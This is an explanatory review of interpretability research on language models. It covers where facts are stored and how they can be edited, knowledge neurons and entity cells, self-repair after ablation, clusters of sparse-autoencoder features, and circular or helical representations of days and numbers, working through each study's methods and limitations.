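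An edit can change a model's answer even at a layer that doesn't store the fact. Suppose the model answers "Seattle" when one number in the residual stream is positive and "Paris" when it is negative, and layer 15 adds 3 to that number. If somebody edits layer 6 to add −5, the total is −2 and the model answers "Paris". Layer 6 had no information about the tower before the edit, and layer 15 still adds 3, so the edit has overridden the fact without removing it.

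Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They note that this would be surprising, since a transformer's layers are not freely interchangeable. Still, Lad and colleagues found that swapping neighbouring middle layers does limited harm, and Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact. If many layers could store a fact, its location is partly an accident of training, and a successful edit shows only where one can change the answer. Hase and colleagues still accept causal tracing as evidence of where activations carry a fact, but they treat where to edit as a separate question.

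### Knowledge neurons

Others have looked for facts in single neurons. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied the 12-layer BERT with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored every MLP neuron at the blank using integrated gradients. The method raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value a in small steps and adds up the slope of the right answer's probability, P, along the way:

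score = a · ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

For a single neuron, this integral equals P(a) − P(0). If the right answer has probability 0.5 normally and 0.3 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.2. The score therefore estimates how much zeroing that neuron alone would lower the probability of the right answer.

A neuron that matters for one wording of a fact might respond to the grammar instead of the fact. Dai and colleagues therefore used about nine wordings per fact and kept only neurons that scored highly on most of them. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. The number is small partly because they adjusted the filter until the average for each type of fact lay between two and five.

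Zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the right answer's probability by 29% of its original value on average, so most of the probability remained. Doubling the neurons' activations raised it by 31% on average. Zeroing neurons chosen simply for being active lowered it by only 1.5%. The doubling result is more informative than the first zeroing result, which follows partly from selecting neurons with a score that already measures the effect of zeroing.

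Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while facts of different types shared 0.09. Some of the neurons therefore seem to be tied to a type of fact more than to a single fact. The neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to sentences stating that Dublin is Ireland's capital, but weakly to one calling Dublin an iconic destination in Ireland, although "Dublin" was the hidden word in both. This is evidence against the idea that they simply promote the word "Dublin", which their position near the output suggests.

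*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, April 2026) applied the method to the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, and reached a different conclusion. Balogh used 20 prompts on unrelated facts and listed the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. Eight neurons each appeared in 16 to 19 of the 20 lists, whereas neurons that store particular facts should differ between a prompt about Paris and one about Jupiter.

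Zeroing the selected neurons raised the right answer's probability by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 prompts, hardly changed for two and fell for one. These neurons tend to promote common words such as "the" and "in". Balogh argues that they route information by strengthening or weakening what attention has already supplied, and that removing them lets the model give the factual answer.

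The rise is puzzling because the method chooses neurons by their scores, and by the formula above, zeroing a single neuron with a high positive score lowers the right answer's probability. If zeroing 20 neurons together raises it, either their effects interact or the ranking included neurons with large negative scores.

The study also covers only 20 prompts and one layer of a small model. In BERT, facts of different types shared almost no neurons, so the overlap may not occur in other models. Balogh extends the argument to ROME, proposing that its edits change routing rather than stored facts. But ROME edits middle layers at the subject's name, while these experiments tested the last layer, which receives a nearly finished prediction.

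Meng and colleagues provide better evidence that knowledge neurons are a poor means of controlling which facts a model states. They tried to edit facts in GPT-2 XL through these neurons, but the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in only 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% before editing.

### Entity cells

A network might also have neurons for a person or place rather than a fact. Neuroscientists call the extreme version of this idea the "grandmother cell", a brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven language models for neurons for people or places, which they call entity cells.

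They used 200 well-known people, places and other subjects. For each one, they gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They rescaled each activation by the neuron's average and standard deviation on 399 general prompts:

z = (activation − average) / standard deviation

They then gave each neuron a stability score (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero):

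S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

Suppose one neuron has a mean z of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 across the prompts, while another has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 6. The first scores 100/2 = 50 and the second 144/6 = 24, so the first scores higher because it responds more consistently. The highest-scoring neuron in the whole network becomes the candidate cell for that subject.

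In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of the candidates were in layers 0 to 5. Yona and colleagues point out that the architecture does not force this result. However, the score may favour early layers, because they have mixed in little of the surrounding text and their neurons should therefore vary less between prompts about the same name. The researchers also used only two prompts per subject, which they say can make the choice of neuron unstable.

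The candidate neurons respond to more than one spelling. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, number 10,941 in layer 2. "FBI" and its full form shared a neuron, and so did "Paris" in several scripts. But the list also gives the same neuron for "Troy" and "Helen of Troy", for "Japan" and "Empire of Japan", and for "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid", a football club. Each pair ends in the same word, so some of these neurons may respond to a word rather than to a particular person or place.

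To test whether a cell was necessary for recalling facts about a subject, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors as low as −3. At −3, a normalised measure of the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the same measure for Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 subjects, suppression caused a substantial loss specific to that subject without breaking the model. The rate was higher for places (56 of 82) than for people (26 of 48).

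Multiplying a cell's activation by −3 is a more severe change than setting it to zero. If a cell supplies 2 of the 10 units of evidence that identify Obama, setting it to zero leaves 8. Multiplying it by −3 leaves 8 − 6 = 2, which could prevent recall even though most of the evidence came from elsewhere. The result shows that these cells have a specific influence, but not that recall requires them.

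The sufficiency test replaced the name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?" The researchers set the layer's activations at "X" to their average over all subjects, then changed the one cell:

new activation = m + α·(v − m)

m is the cell's average value over subjects, and v is its usual value for the chosen subject. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable next tokens.

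This recovered 63.3% of answers (69 of 109), compared with 1.8% for the average activations alone and 1.8% for another subject's cell. The 131 subjects that passed the suppression test had 262 questions, but the result covers only the 109 that the model could answer when given the real name. For each subject, the researchers also chose the best α from nine values between 1 and 200, which they acknowledge makes the result optimistic. The highest values put the cell's activation far outside its normal range.

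Even with those limits, the difference between the right cell and a wrong one is large, and hard to explain unless the right cell helps to identify the subject. A neuron always adds the same direction to the residual stream and only the strength varies, so it probably does not contain every answer itself. Yona and colleagues interpret the cells as access points to facts held in many other places, which would mean the cells help to recognise the subject rather than store facts about it.

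Other models gave weaker results. The table shows how many of the 200 subjects passed the suppression test and how many of those also passed an injection test. A subject passed the injection test if injecting the right cells restored at least 30% of the answer's normal probability and beat the controls.

| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
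| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In the last four models, candidate cells were also generally deeper in the network and spread over more layers. In OLMo, suppressing the Obama cell also damaged recall about Trump. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same cell for 190 of the 200 subjects, so the cells persist through further training of one model better than they transfer between model families. The clear evidence comes from one model, so these results don't establish that language models in general have entity cells.

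### One fact in several question formats

If a model stored each fact once, it should use the same weights to recall that fact for an open question as for a multiple-choice one. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva tested this in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (June 2026), using facts such as countries' capitals and the instruments musicians play.

They first followed 230 facts through 105 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in its training. If the model kept each fact in a single store, a fact it could retrieve in one format should also have been available in any other format it had learned to handle. In 47.9% of 1,031 cases, it was not. However, a format counted as learned once the model could retrieve only a quarter of the facts in it, so many of these failures could reflect poor skill with the format, which weakens the evidence against a single store.

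When the model could pick out a fact from options or judge it true or false, it often still could not produce the answer itself. Facts that it could already produce transferred more often to the other formats. This pattern could also arise with only one store of facts, because a faint trace of a fact might be enough to recognise an answer but too weak to produce one.

Elhelo and colleagues then looked inside four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each fact and format, they trained a mask, a list of on-off switches that selects attention heads and MLP neurons. Training pushed the selected set to meet four conditions:

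- zeroing it should make the model fail on that fact in that format;
- copying its activations into a prompt with the subject blanked out should restore the answer;
- neither intervention should affect other facts, or the same fact in other formats;
- the set should be small.

For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, zeroing the selected parts cut accuracy on the target by 29 to 89%, depending on the format. No other format or group of facts lost more than 8%. Copying the activations recovered 69 to 102% of the accuracy lost by blanking out the subject. These results are for wordings that were not used to train the masks.

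This shows that one can separate a fact's formats at the level of neurons and heads. It doesn't clearly show that the model keeps a separate copy of the fact for each format, because the training searched for parts that affect only one format. The selected parts might route or read out the fact for one format, while all formats share the same store. A useful control would be to train masks to separate two arbitrary groups of wordings in the same format. If that worked equally well, the separation would have little to do with format.

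Elhelo and colleagues also let the models reason in writing before answering. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the parts for one format cut accuracy on landmarks' countries by 20 to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30% when it reasoned first. When the parts for a different format were removed, the most harmful choice cut accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers but by 11 to 31% with reasoning. Written reasoning seems to let the model reach a fact through parts it normally uses for other formats. Longer answers also give a removal more chances to cause an error, which may partly explain why removing another format's parts did more harm when the model reasoned. Anyone trying to delete a fact may therefore find that the model fails a direct question but still recovers the answer by reasoning.

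### Self-repair

Ablation can also mislead when other parts of the network compensate for the part removed, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer during factual recall, another often compensated. They also found that late MLPs tend to lower the score of the most likely answer. Self-repair occurred even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might be expected to lead a network to compensate for missing parts.

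Suppose an attention head normally adds 4 to the score of "Seattle", and a later neuron adds 1 minus half of whatever the head adds. The neuron then adds −1, and the total is 3. Without the head, the neuron adds 1, and the total is 1. The score falls by 2, which correctly measures the effect of removing the head but understates the 4 that the head normally contributes.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads on a broad sample of text. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model compensated for the removal, which is called self-repair, but the amount varied and was rarely enough to restore the full effect of the head. Part of the self-repair came from a sparse set of MLP neurons that normally erase the output of earlier components. The process was noisy, and no single mechanism seemed to explain it.

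In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that such neurons oppose the earlier part all the time, rather than switching on in response to damage. An ablation removes what they were opposing. The neuron in the example above behaves this way, since it follows the same formula before and after the head is removed.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models that had to judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, they varied their signal in steps. With λ = 1 the core has its normal activation, with λ = −1 it has the activation from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and with λ = 0 it is halfway between. If a later part responds in proportion, its contribution E should follow a straight line:

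E(λ) = own + γ·λ

With own = 1 and γ = −2, the part contributes −1 normally and +1 when the core carries no signal, as in the example. If a part switched on only after damage, its contribution would instead stay level and then rise. The researchers fitted lines to the contributions at λ = 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict those at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions explained 65 to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

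Of 81 later neurons and directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52, meaning they opposed the core, and positive in 16. Parts with positive slopes have the opposite effect on an ablation, because they weaken along with the core and make its removal look more damaging. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, since Ahmad and colleagues selected parts that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", and studied verdicts on statements rather than the recall of names.

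Their scale also shows how serious Hanna and colleagues' objection to zeroing can be. Suppose a core neuron has the value 5 for a true statement and 3 for the matching false one, so the neutral value is 4. Setting the neuron to zero then corresponds to λ = −4, well past the value for a false statement. The knowledge-neuron and question-format experiments have the same problem because they also set activations to zero. A 29% fall in either one therefore does not measure what share of a fact the removed parts held.

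## Clusters of related features inside language models

The studies of facts searched for one feature at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives researchers thousands of features at once, each with its own direction in activation space. They can therefore also study how features are arranged, in particular whether features active in the same texts have similar directions.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two directions of length one, it equals their dot product, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

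### Neighbours in direction

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They found neighbourhoods of related features, including one around a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The closer two features' directions were, the more closely related their concepts tended to be. The number of neighbours depended on the size of the SAE. For example, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE became two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

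Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that SAE features can have similar directions without being active together, and vice versa, even if the SAE rebuilds every activation perfectly. Suppose a layer's output always lies along (1, 0). An SAE could have two features with that direction, one active on code and the other on prose. Their cosine similarity is 1, but they are never active together. Now suppose the output is always a multiple of (1, 1). An SAE could rebuild it from features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are always active together but have a cosine similarity of 0. Whether similar directions and joint activity occur together in a real SAE therefore has to be measured.

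### Counting shared blocks of text

Li, Michaud and colleagues (*The Geometry of Concepts*, 2025) made that measurement on an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on the residual stream at layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2b. They ran the model on 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large collection of text and code, and split up to 1,024 tokens of each document into blocks of 256. They counted a feature as active if its strength exceeded 1, and two features as co-occurring if both were active in the same block, even on different tokens. The counts therefore mostly reflect shared topics and types of document.

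To turn the counts into a measure of association, Li and colleagues used the phi coefficient. If m₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features are active, m₀₀ the number in which neither is, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers in which only one is, then

φ = (m₁₁·m₀₀ − m₁₀·m₀₁) / √(n_i·(N − n_i)·n_j·(N − n_j))

where N is the number of blocks and n_i and n_j are the numbers in which each feature is active. Here is an invented example with 100 blocks:

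| | Feature j active | Feature j inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Feature i active | 8 | 2 |
| Feature i inactive | 2 | 88 |

φ is (8·88 − 2·2)/√(10·90·10·90) = 700/900, or 0.78. If the features were unrelated, they would share only one block on average, and φ would be (1·81 − 9·9)/900 = 0. A simpler measure, the share of blocks in which the two features agree, would be 96% in the first case and still 82% in the second, because both features are usually inactive.

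Li and colleagues then applied spectral clustering, which divides items into a chosen number of groups so that strong associations fall mostly within groups. They gave the algorithm no information about the features' directions. With two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. The researchers call these groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain. The code-and-mathematics group also appeared with four other measures of co-occurrence, although φ matched the features' directions best. The researchers chose the number of groups, so neither two nor three is the model's true number of lobes.

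### Significance and strength

Li and colleagues compared the groups with the features' directions in two tests. In the first, they clustered the features again using only cosine similarity and measured how well the two sets of groups agreed, using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The score was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the labels. In the second, they trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction and tested it on a held-out 20% of the features. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers trained on random directions.

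These figures leave almost no chance that the match is a coincidence, but they do not measure how close the match is. Each is a difference divided by the spread of the chance results, and with thousands of features that spread is tiny. For 16,384 features in two equal groups, shuffling the labels typically changes the adjusted mutual information by only about 0.00006. A result 954 standard deviations above chance would then be about 0.06, which corresponds to two groupings that agree on 64% of features, compared with 50% by chance. With ten equal groups, the same significance would correspond to about 0.16. Li and colleagues varied the number of groups, so neither value estimates their result. They show the effect sizes only in a chart, without stating the values, so the text supports a real association but not a strong one.

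The comparison with random directions is also easy to pass, because any link between direction and group is enough. Part of the link might come from how often features are active. If one feature is active in 1% of blocks and another in 50%, φ can't exceed 0.10, even if the rarer feature never appears without the more common one. Clustering by φ therefore tends to separate rare features from common ones. In another SAE for the same layer, Li and colleagues found that a feature's direction was related to its frequency. Repeating the tests on features of similar frequency would show how much of the match remains.

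### What the picture and the SAE can add

The best-known evidence for the lobes is a picture in which the code-and-mathematics features occupy one side of a cloud of points. Li and colleagues drew it with t-SNE, an algorithm that keeps close neighbours close on the page but does not reliably preserve larger distances. A flat page can hold only three points that are all equally far apart, whereas Gemma-2-2b's 2,304-dimensional residual stream can hold 2,305. Any flat picture of thousands of nearly perpendicular directions must therefore make some look much further apart than others. The sizes of clusters and the gaps between them may be products of the algorithm.

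The two statistical tests avoid this problem because they use the original directions. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), which studies features for informal language that recur across several languages, also measures cosine similarity in the full space and uses a flat picture only as an illustration. The shared features' directions were more similar to each other than those of random features, which had an average similarity of about 0.001.

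The SAE may be a more serious source of distortion, because its training can make features that occur together look closer than they are in the network. Suppose the network represents "code" along (1, 0) and "Python" along (0, 1), and Python never occurs without code. A Python token then gives the activation (1, 1). An SAE with those two features needs both to reconstruct it, with a total strength of 2. In a fault called absorption, the SAE lowers its sparsity penalty by instead learning a Python feature along (0.71, 0.71), which reconstructs the activation by itself with a strength of 1.41. This Python feature has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the code feature, although the network's directions are at right angles. The two SAE features are no longer active on the same token, but they will still co-occur in a 256-token block that contains both Python and other code.

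Li and colleagues did not test for this effect. They did find that variation was more concentrated in a few directions among SAE features than among the layer's raw activations, as would be expected if the SAE adds some of the structure. They do not explain why the structure forms. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes a related kind of structure to which words appear together in text, which would place its origin in the language model's training data. Repeating the analysis on single MLP neurons, which need no SAE, could help distinguish between the two explanations.

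Another worry is that SAEs trained from different starting points find different features. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) partly address this in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. They studied DINOv2, an image model, with a more reproducible kind of SAE, whose directions must be mixtures of real activations. They ranked the SAE's 32,000 features by importance for classifying images, outlining objects and judging depth. The top 100 features for each task had more similar directions than random features from the same dictionary. They also found pairs of features with opposite directions that seemed to be the two ends of one property. A clustering method based on cosine similarity would treat such a pair as completely unlike.

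Features can also lie close together for reasons other than topic. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) scores features by how widely their activation depends on the surrounding text. Features with similar directions had similar scores, even when their descriptions had no obvious connection, while features with nearly identical descriptions had very different scores.

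### An atlas of groups that respond alike

One can also group features by their responses and ignore their directions altogether. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, did this in July 2026 with SAEs for all 26 layers of Gemma2-2B. They recorded each feature's average activation on sentences from the answers to benchmark questions. After discarding features that were rarely active or responded too broadly, they had 25,968 left, about 6% of the total. They assigned each of these to the group with the lowest cost:

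cost = 1 − cos(z, μ) + 0.01·(average distance in layers)

Here z is the feature's compressed response profile, and μ is the group's average profile. The last term penalises groups that spread over distant layers. Suppose half of a group's features are in layer 4 and half in layer 8. A feature in layer 10 is on average four layers away from them, so if its profile has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the group's average, the cost is 0.4 + 0.04 = 0.44.

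This produced 270 groups, which Sun and colleagues call parcels, with between 19 and 577 features each. They tried every multiple of ten up to 300 and chose the number with the best combined score for cluster quality and a language model's ratings of the groups' descriptions. The same procedure gave 240 groups for Llama-3.1-8B. The groups stayed fairly stable when the clustering settings were changed, with an average overlap of 0.79, but all these runs used the same SAEs.

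To test whether each group had a coherent subject, Sun and colleagues compared the ten texts that activated it most, using a separate model that turns texts into vectors. The average similarity was 0.638 within groups and 0.433 between them. The test statistic they report is the highest possible for 270 groups, which means that every group's texts were more similar to each other than to those of other groups. The gap was smaller in Gemma2-9B-IT (0.551 against 0.421) and about the same in Llama-3.1-8B (0.628 against 0.434).

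These numbers measure similarity between texts, not between directions in activation space, so they do not show that a group's features lie close together. Some of the similarity may also come from the benchmarks. If a group responds mainly to one benchmark, its top texts will share a format as well as a subject. Comparing them with other texts from the same benchmark would control for this.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether descriptions of the groups, written by a language model, could predict which groups would be most active on 40 data sets not used to build the atlas. The predictions were better than those from random groups, single neurons and keywords, but far from precise. In Llama-3.1-8B, their correlation with the actual activations was 0.27, compared with 0.17 for the best alternative.

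### Changing a group's activity

Sun and colleagues linked the groups to 45 abilities, such as causal reasoning, and tested the links by suppressing groups. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing the group most closely linked to an ability lowered the average log-probability of the right answer's tokens by 1.08, compared with 0.17 for unrelated groups. The typical probability of a correct token therefore fell to 34% of its original value with the linked group suppressed, and to 84% with unrelated groups suppressed. The drops in log-probability were much smaller in Gemma2-9B-IT, at 0.11 and 0.03.

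This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sun and colleagues had chosen the links partly by how much steering or suppressing each group changed performance on the same abilities. They also don't report matching the control groups for size, although Llama's groups range from 26 to 831 features. Suppression also did more than remove a group's contribution. It subtracted each feature's highest recorded activation, so a feature with a maximum of 10 and a current activation of 2 would end up at −8.

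The atlas was more useful for changing behaviour. Sun and colleagues compared successful and failed refusals of harmful requests, then strengthened up to three groups that were more active in the successes and suppressed up to three that were more active in the failures. On one set of harmful requests, Gemma2-2B's refusal rate rose from 38.3% to 98.6%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 72.4% to 79.8%. These rates don't measure whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests.

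Some groups seem to have counterparts in other models. Sun and colleagues matched groups across the three models by their descriptions, and the activations of matched groups corresponded better than those of random pairs. Three people then judged 100 matched pairs from the two Gemma models. By majority vote, 53 pairs had the same function, 24 had partly similar functions and 21 had different ones, while the other two had no majority. These pairs were chosen for their similar descriptions, so the 77% judged at least partly similar does not mean that 77% of all groups recur. The three people did not judge any matches between Gemma and Llama.

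### Two meanings of "region"

The groups in this atlas are spread across the network's layers. One that responds to contradictions has features in layers 4 to 7, 11, 13 and 15. Sun and colleagues call the groups "non-spatial" and contrast them with areas of the cortex, which are patches of continuous tissue. Some groups may also contain redundant features, because SAEs at successive layers of the residual stream can each learn a feature for the same signal, and those features will respond alike.

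Li and colleagues study a different kind of region, a set of similar directions within one layer's activation space. A researcher can find such a region from the SAE's weights, without running the model, and use it to predict the effects of steering. Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 5 times the first also adds 2 along the second.

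In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether this overlap makes features easier to steer. For each feature related to refusal, they found the smallest multiple that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features whose 50 nearest neighbours were closer in direction tended to need smaller multiples. The rank correlation was −0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, but only about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it disappeared at the deepest layer tested in Gemma-2-2B. Closeness predicted which features needed less steering better than it predicted how much each one needed. How often features were active together added little to the prediction, although many of them were never active on the 99 prompts used. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, which the same overlap could make worse.

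The activity of the functional groups can also indicate what kind of text the model is processing or whether an answer is likely to be wrong. Sun and colleagues used this activity, together with the connections between groups, to detect false answers. Given one true and one false answer, their detector would rank the false one as more suspect 68% of the time in Gemma2-2B and 84% in Gemma2-9B-IT, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing a functional group means changing many features, often at several layers.

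Neither kind of region shows whether two features have the same effect on the model's output. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that two earlier features can jointly activate a later one even if neither has a direction close to it. Suvorikova and colleagues derive how the measures combine for two features in the same layer. If the rest of the network were linear,

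similarity of effects = co-activation × cos(effect of direction 1, effect of direction 2)

where co-activation runs from 0 to 1 and the cosine compares the changes that the two directions cause in the output. With a co-activation of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.3, the similarity is only 0.27. Later layers can also turn two perpendicular directions into the same change in the output, so the angle between features in one layer is not enough to predict whether removing one would have the same effect as removing the other.

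## Days, numbers and positions: quantities represented in order

Days, numbers, dates and places have an agreed order, so researchers can check whether a model's activations follow it. These checks have produced the clearest evidence of systematic order in ordinary networks, and that order is in activation space. Subject areas are harder to check because there is no agreed answer to whether, for example, a cluster of biology features belongs nearer to history than to law.

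### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features that need more than one direction. They clustered SAE features by cosine similarity, rebuilt each activation from one cluster alone, and plotted the results along their principal components, the directions in which they varied most. In GPT-2, the seven days lay around a circle in calendar order in one cluster's plot. Months and the years of the twentieth century were arranged in the same way in other clusters' plots. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

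The researchers first spotted the circles by eye, so they could have favoured attractive plots. But they also scored 1,000 groups by how hard each was to split into simpler features, and the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

A circle suits calendar arithmetic. If the days are equally spaced around a unit circle, they are 360/7 = 51.4° apart. With Monday at 0°, Friday is at 205.7°, with coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). Adding three days means rotating by 154.3°, which takes Friday to 360°, the same point as Monday, (1, 0). On a straight line from Monday at 0 to Sunday at 6, the same sum would give 7, and the model would need another step to convert that to 0.

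Engels and colleagues tested the models on 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the day prompts and 125 of the month prompts right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

To test whether the two larger models use the circle, they trained a linear probe on the first five principal components at the day's token. For day d, the probe's target was

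circle(d) = (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole layer from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, the intervention worked nearly as well in the plane found by clustering SAE features without information about the order of the days. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, the angle largely determined which day Mistral answered.

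### Seven points or a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues also found that "very late on Monday" moved Monday's activation towards Tuesday, and "very early" moved it towards Sunday. This suggested that the ring represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested that idea in *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026) and found little support for it.

One experiment fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B, then moved the layer 2 activation around the ring in equal steps. The model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60° apart on the ring. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3°, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by about as much as clock times did.

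The model also made no detectable use of the shifts. With prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the day's representation halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along a direction that separates early from late times, which lies outside the ring, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day almost at right angles to the ring.

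When a prompt was evenly split between two days, the activation stayed near one of them and moved towards the centre, so it did not land in the gap between the two days either.

The evidence supports the view that the network represents weekdays as seven points in calendar order, with nothing meaningful between them. Weekday names account for much of the step-like change in output, although a weaker sevenfold pattern remained when Gupta and colleagues excluded them. Weekdays are also discrete, so the result may not extend to continuous quantities such as temperature.

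### A helix for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add whole numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number a as a straight line combined with several circles:

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), cos(2πa/T₂), …]

C is a fitted matrix, and the periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100. With one period, this describes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The version with four periods is also called a helix.

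Each circle carries different information. On the circle of period 10, a number's angle gives its last digit, at 36° per unit. For 27 + 35, the angles are 7 × 36 = 252° and 5 × 36 = 180°. They add up to 432°, which is the same as 72°, so the last digit is 2. On the circle of period 100, at 3.6° per unit, the angles are 97.2° and 126°, and their sum, 223.2°, corresponds to 62.

To test whether the models use this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a prompt with the wrong first number and patched in the fitted helix value for the right one. For comparison, they also patched in the real activation, its first nine principal components, and a polynomial fit. The table shows the largest resulting rise in the right answer's score at any layer.

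| Task | Real activation | Nine components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers most of the effect with only nine functions of a. The circles account for most of this, since leaving out the straight line lowers the score only from 7.21 to 6.83. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the result depends on numerical order and not just on the helix's flexibility. On three of the other tasks, the nine components did better than the helix, which suggests that number representations have structure beyond it.

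Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as in the example. In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert that helix into an answer.

### Calendar sums use the number circles

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers rather than rotating the weekday circle. For "What month is six months after August?", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

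Their main evidence comes from patching between tasks. They trained a method to find small subspaces of the residual stream that carry the answer, then copied only those subspaces from one prompt to another. Patching from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Across all such patches, the model gave the predicted month about as often as it normally answers correctly. Patching from a month question into an addition prompt produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never produced a month.

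The model's errors fit this account. It was right every time the answer fell within the same year, but only 55% of the time when the count passed December. Rotation around a circle would make both cases equally easy. When the model was wrong, it had often computed the correct sum internally but failed to convert it back to a month.

The addition itself is fairly localised. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. These fall into groups whose periods match those of the number circles. Zeroing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%. Most of the 28 also passed the selection test for months, weekdays or hours.

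Engels and colleagues described the circles as the unit of computation in these tasks. Their interventions changed the starting day at its own token, which shows that the model reads the day from the circle but not how it adds three days. At the last token, where the addition takes place, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum. Their study covered only one model, so Mistral may use another method.

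### Maps of places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for representations of latitude, longitude and historical dates in Llama-2 models. They ran tens of thousands of names through the models and trained linear probes to predict the coordinates or date associated with each name from the activation at its last token.

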